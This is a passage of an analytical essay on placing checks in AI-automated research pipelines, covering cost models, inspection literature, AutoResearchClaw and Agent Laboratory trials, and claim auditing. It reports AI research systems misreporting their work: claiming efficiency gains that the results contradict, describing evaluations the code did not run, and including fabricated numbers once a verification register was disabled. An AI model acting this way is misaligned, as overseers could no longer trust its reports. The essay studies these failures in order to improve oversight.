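Regularly spaced checks suit a long, uniform calculation, but the stages of a research pipeline differ greatly in risk and in the resources they use. Suppose two stages that use few resources go wrong 5% and 10% of the time, and the next stage is an experiment that uses 10 units. Both earlier stages are right with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the experiment has a 14.5% chance of starting from a bad input. A perfect check just before the experiment saves an average of 0.145 × 10 = 1.45 units, so it is worth doing if it uses less than that.

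The same check would prevent only 0.5 units of wasted experiments if placed after the first stage. It would prevent none if placed after the experiment, though it could still stop a false result. The 1.45 units include only the first attempt. If the laboratory repeats the experiment until the inputs are right, and every repeat carries the same risk, the expected waste is 1.70 units.

For a fallible check, the value is

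value = P(wrong) × s × L − P(right) × f × R − V

Here s is the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects, and f is the share of right outputs that it rejects, as in the retry formula. L is the cost of the work that a bad input would waste, R is the cost of redoing the earlier stages after a false alarm, and V is the cost of the check. If the checker rejects 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, and the two cheap stages cost 1 unit each, the check is worth running if it costs less than about 1.07 units.

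Adding an analysis stage makes the choice less obvious. In the next table, the analysis costs 2 units and goes wrong 20% of the time, while the experiment goes wrong 5% of the time. Each check is perfect and costs half a unit. After a failed check, the laboratory repeats every step since the previous check. With no errors and no checks, the project would cost 14 units.

| Where the laboratory checks | Expected total cost |
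|---|---|
| At the end only | 22.3 |
| Before the experiment and at the end | 19.4 |
| After the experiment and at the end | 18.5 |
| Before and after the experiment, and at the end | 17.1 |
| After every stage | 17.4 |

Checking after every stage is slightly worse than skipping only the check between the two cheap stages. It is the best plan only if a check costs less than about 0.18 units. An automatic test might cost that little, but a scientist's review probably would not. If every error rate were ten times lower, a single check at the end would be cheapest. Better agents should therefore need fewer intermediate checks, provided that someone has measured the improvement.

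### What factories learned about inspection

Manufacturers have used calculations like this since the 1960s. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) varied both the amount and location of inspection, and showed that the plan with the lowest total cost of inspection and scrap lies in a small subset of the possible plans. In *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, White (1966) found that under certain conditions the best plan is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it at each stage. If every item is equally likely to be defective and costs the same to inspect, any reason to inspect one applies to all of them. *Optimal Screening Plans for Nonserial Production Systems* reaches a similar result for production networks that don't form a single line. Many research projects have this structure, for example when a literature review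 and a data analysis both feed into one conclusion.

*Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* shows how to find the best plan for placing checks without comparing every possible plan. It treats each possible check as a stop and the expected cost of the work between two stops as the distance between them, so the best plan is the shortest route. A twelve-stage pipeline with a compulsory final check has 2,048 possible plans but only 78 distances between stops. A second version of the model handles limited inspection capacity, which is the usual situation for a scientist who can spare an hour a day.

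These results suggest that a laboratory should usually check every output of a risky stage and none from a safe one, rather than a tenth of everything. But the shortest-route models assume that defects are independent and that the factory knows how often they occur. A laboratory that has just connected a new agent doesn't know its error rates, and spot checks are a good way to measure them, even if they remove few errors.

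Factory inspectors also make mistakes. Eppen and Hurst (1974) allowed for this in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, and found that each stage usually has one range of conditions in which it is best to inspect and one in which it is best not to. Later models also calculated how many times to repeat a fallible test. For research, that number depends on whether the repeats can fail for the same reason.

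### Where a check is worth most

The value formula shows why irreversible steps deserve a check even when errors are unlikely. If a robot will use up a sample worth 1,000 units and its instructions have a 1% chance of being wrong, a perfect check is worth 10 units, as much as the whole experiment in the earlier example. The same reasoning applies before an agent deletes raw data or sends a result to someone who will act on it. Some of these checks take little effort, such as simulating the robot's commands or comparing the vials with the planned layout.

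Data that feed back into a model need a stricter check than data that end up in a table. Rejecting the false 180° reading that misled La Agente Óptima's search could have prevented up to eight misdirected experiments. The check should be as strict about poor readings as about good ones, because the optimiser is less likely to correct a falsely poor reading on its own.

A stage without a clear measure of success, such as body tracking in the fly pipeline, is harder to check. Labelling a few hundred frames once would probably be a better use of a scientist's time than watching the output of every run. The labels would give the agent a score to improve and the pipeline an automatic check for later runs.

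The final claims need a check because an error from any stage can reach them, and no later stage can catch it. But a final check comes too late to fix a badly designed experiment, as one of the trials of human assistance shows.

### AutoResearchClaw with and without guidance

AutoResearchClaw, one of the research systems in ResearchFlow-Eval, divides a project into 23 stages, from choosing a question to verifying citations. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran it on ten machine-learning topics with seven schedules of human input. They wrote the expert guidance as scripts and gave it to the system at set stages. Each finished paper got a score out of 10, and 5 or higher counted as acceptance.

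| When the system received guidance | Valid papers, of ten topics | Accepted | Average score of valid papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 2 | 4.03 |
| Literature screening, experiment design and final quality check | 10 | 5 | 5.03 |
| Three points before the experiment | 8 | 3 | 4.28 |
| Three points after the experiment | 6 | 3 | 5.08 |
| All six of those points before and after | 8 | 7 | 7.27 |
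| Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 3 | 4.86 |
| All 23 stages | 10 | 5 | 5.19 |

Liu and colleagues report that the share of valid papers accepted was 25% without guidance, 87.5% with guidance at six targeted points, and 50% with guidance at every stage.

Before one experiment, the script cut the design from 240 combinations to 60, which the system could finish in time. After the experiments, the scripts kept the claims within what the results supported. When guidance came only late, four topics ended without a valid paper because late guidance could not supply missing evidence. Across all seven schedules, 11 of the 13 invalid runs stopped when the system was about to draft the paper and found no usable measurements. A check on the design could have stopped many of these runs much earlier.

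Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted guidance is better than approval at every stage, because routine approvals add noise. The evidence is weak, since the difference between seven and five acceptances on ten topics could easily be chance. They also say that each schedule delivered the same guidance at the stages it covered, so the system with guidance at all 23 stages should have received everything in the six-point scripts. The difference would then have to come from the extra approvals, from luck, or from additional pauses in the six-point schedule when the system seemed uncertain. Those pauses may explain why the paper reports 19 interventions for that schedule in its text but six in its table.

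The gain over no guidance is better supported. Scores on the same topics rose by 3.21 points on average, but the score for the topic that Liu and colleagues describe in detail came from the pipeline's own quality check. That topic was a comparison of methods of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly holding some data back. Without guidance, the system tried eight methods and reported exactly zero bias for all eight. An automatic check flagged the conditions as identical, but the run continued to a finished paper. In the guided run, the script included an instruction to make sure that the methods gave different outcomes, and the system found real differences between nine methods.

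Ordinary review would probably achieve less than the scripts did, because a supervisor would seldom know in advance which fault to ask about. The warning in the unguided run is more encouraging, because software had already detected the symptom and all that was missing was a way for it to stop the run.

### Live supervisors

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested live supervision with older models. A researcher reviewed the work after each subtask and could approve it or send it back with notes. Outside reviewers gave the resulting papers an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for papers the system wrote alone. The average accepted paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, scores about 5.9.

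Supervision raised the ratings for quality and soundness but barely changed those for significance and contribution. This fits the idea that a check can remove errors from a project without making its question more important. The size of the gain is very uncertain, because each researcher supervised only two papers and the rounded averages suggest that about four researchers took part. The researchers also rated the experiments lower than readers of the unsupervised papers had. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of getting the agents to do exactly what the researchers wanted.

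The data-to-paper system turns a dataset into a manuscript. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024) reports that a few short review comments were enough to overcome errors even on complex tasks. The system links results in the manuscript to the code and data behind them, which makes such comments easier to write.

These trials measured the effect of human help as well as checking. A person who shrinks an experiment or suggests a missing method adds knowledge the system lacked, and would improve the paper even if every earlier output had been correct. To measure checking alone, researchers would have to limit the supervisor to accepting or rejecting each output without explaining why.

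### Auditing one claim at a time

Before judging a finished report, a reader has to find the evidence behind it. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that this tracing becomes the bottleneck once agents can write reports easily. Ordinary provenance records show which program produced a file, but not which result supports a particular sentence. Rasheed and colleagues propose that the pipeline store the evidence for and against each key claim, and they suggest four measures for judging these records.

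| Measure | What an auditor would want to know |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | How many claims have a link to evidence |
| Provenance soundness | Whether the linked evidence really supports the claim |
| Contradiction transparency | Whether the report shows conflicting evidence |
| Audit effort | How much work it takes to verify a claim |

An independent evaluation of The AI Scientist illustrates the need to link claims to a project's original goal. In one project, the system aimed to reduce the computing resources used in training while maintaining accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did resource use. The manuscript still claimed improved training efficiency, with accuracy as its main evidence. A reviewer who checks only whether the text matches the accuracy figures will find nothing wrong, but a link from the claim to the original goal would show the reviewer that resource use also had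 to be checked.

In another project, the plan required cross-validation with several settings. Later versions of the code effectively tested only one, but the paper still described the full evaluation. Rasheed and colleagues suggest storing such requirements as structured data, so software can compare them with the code and results throughout the project.

Whether anyone audits the claims depends on how much effort it takes. Verifying 100 claims takes 33 hours at 20 minutes each, but a little over three hours at two minutes each. An auditor without time to check every claim can start with the riskiest ones. In the Kosmos audit, checking only the 19 synthesis statements would have found 8 errors, about twice as many as checking 19 statements chosen at random.

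A wrong link may also be worse than none, because readers may trust a sentence just for having a link. Rasheed and colleagues cite a test of deep research systems in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. An auditor therefore needs to follow at least some of the links, including ones that look routine.

### What automatic checkers can take over

Software can follow some links without a person. AutoResearchClaw records every number its experiments produce in a register that the paper-writing agent can read but not change. The system rejects the draft if the abstract or results contain a number that is not in the register.

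Liu and colleagues tested the system without this check, keeping the best of three attempts on each of the ten topics. The number of accepted papers rose from three to five, but three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced. A laboratory that judged the check by the number of accepted papers would have removed it, even though it was blocking fabricated results.

The register works because the rule is exact and the writer cannot alter the evidence. However, it checks only whether the reported numbers came from the experiments, not whether they answer the research question. The paper with eight identical zeros passed because the experiments really had produced zeros.

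Reviewing agents can consider that kind of question, but they are less dependable, partly because they often rely on the same evidence as the writer and miss the same errors. In the *Agent Laboratory* trial, automated reviewers gave the unsupervised papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, slightly above the average for an accepted NeurIPS paper, while human reviewers gave them 3.8. A pipeline that used the automated scores as its final check would have passed papers that human reviewers considered well below standard.

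Luo and colleagues found that giving the reviewer the logs and code helps. Where a test exists that does not depend on a model's judgement, it is better. Such tests also take little enough compute to run after every stage, which leaves people free to do the checks that no rule covers.

### How much people can review

At Google DeepMind, one of the most automated research organisations, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to its own figures from October 2026. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported that AI made 91.3% of the changes as of September, but that only 11.9% of the requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

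The figure describes how people worked, so it doesn't show how many changes would have failed without them. Some people may have given a third instruction out of habit or to improve code that already worked. The figure also doesn't show that the autonomous 11.9% were correct. Still, it makes it hard to argue that people are no longer needed between stages, since software is easier to test than most research.

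OpenAI's agents also had mixed results. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of tasks checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A laboratory could reasonably let such agents watch its training runs and have its engineers focus on the core code.

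People have limited attention for checking agents' work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work in OpenAI's research organisation. In June 2026, the agents' total effort was still less than the people's. If an agent-workday is eight hours, there are now about 25 hours of agent work for each person's workday. Reviewing that work would take a person two and a half hours at six minutes per agent-hour, or the entire day at 20 minutes.

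Fully automated paper writing produces a larger review backlog. One system in the survey by Kong and colleagues wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. If carefully reviewing a paper and its files takes a working day, one person would need about five months for all 100. Kong and colleagues conclude that systems produce results faster than anyone can verify them, and that collaboration under human control remains the most reliable arrangement. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

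The argument for fewer human checks is strong when the reviewer would approve everything anyway. Waiting for approval of a stage can take longer than repeating it. Frequent approvals also take time that a reviewer could spend on one difficult output. But removing the checks is safe only if other tests find the same errors.

Reviewers may also become less careful as bad outputs become rarer. In the twelve-step example from the retry formula, the chain succeeds 76% of the time when the checker catches 80% of errors. If the checker is a person whose attention fades until they catch only 50%, the success rate falls to 51%. Neither trial of human assistance could have shown a decline in attention, because Liu and colleagues scripted the guidance and each supervisor in *Agent Laboratory* handled only two papers.

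Over-trust can become part of the software. AutoResearchClaw's SmartPause feature stops for a person when the system's estimated uncertainty is high. It pauses more often at stages where the person has frequently overruled the system, and lets stages with a long record of approvals continue without stopping. This is a sensible way to save attention if the approvals were careful, but if the person approved out of habit, the software will remove checks from a stage that nobody has really examined.

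A laboratory can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the outputs they check, as Setty and colleagues did to test AEGIS. The planted errors should include plausible but incorrect numbers and wrong interpretations, as well as missing files. Before work continues, somebody must remove any planted errors that the reviewers missed. Even a reviewer who catches 30 out of 30 planted errors could still be missing up to about 12% of errors of the same kind.
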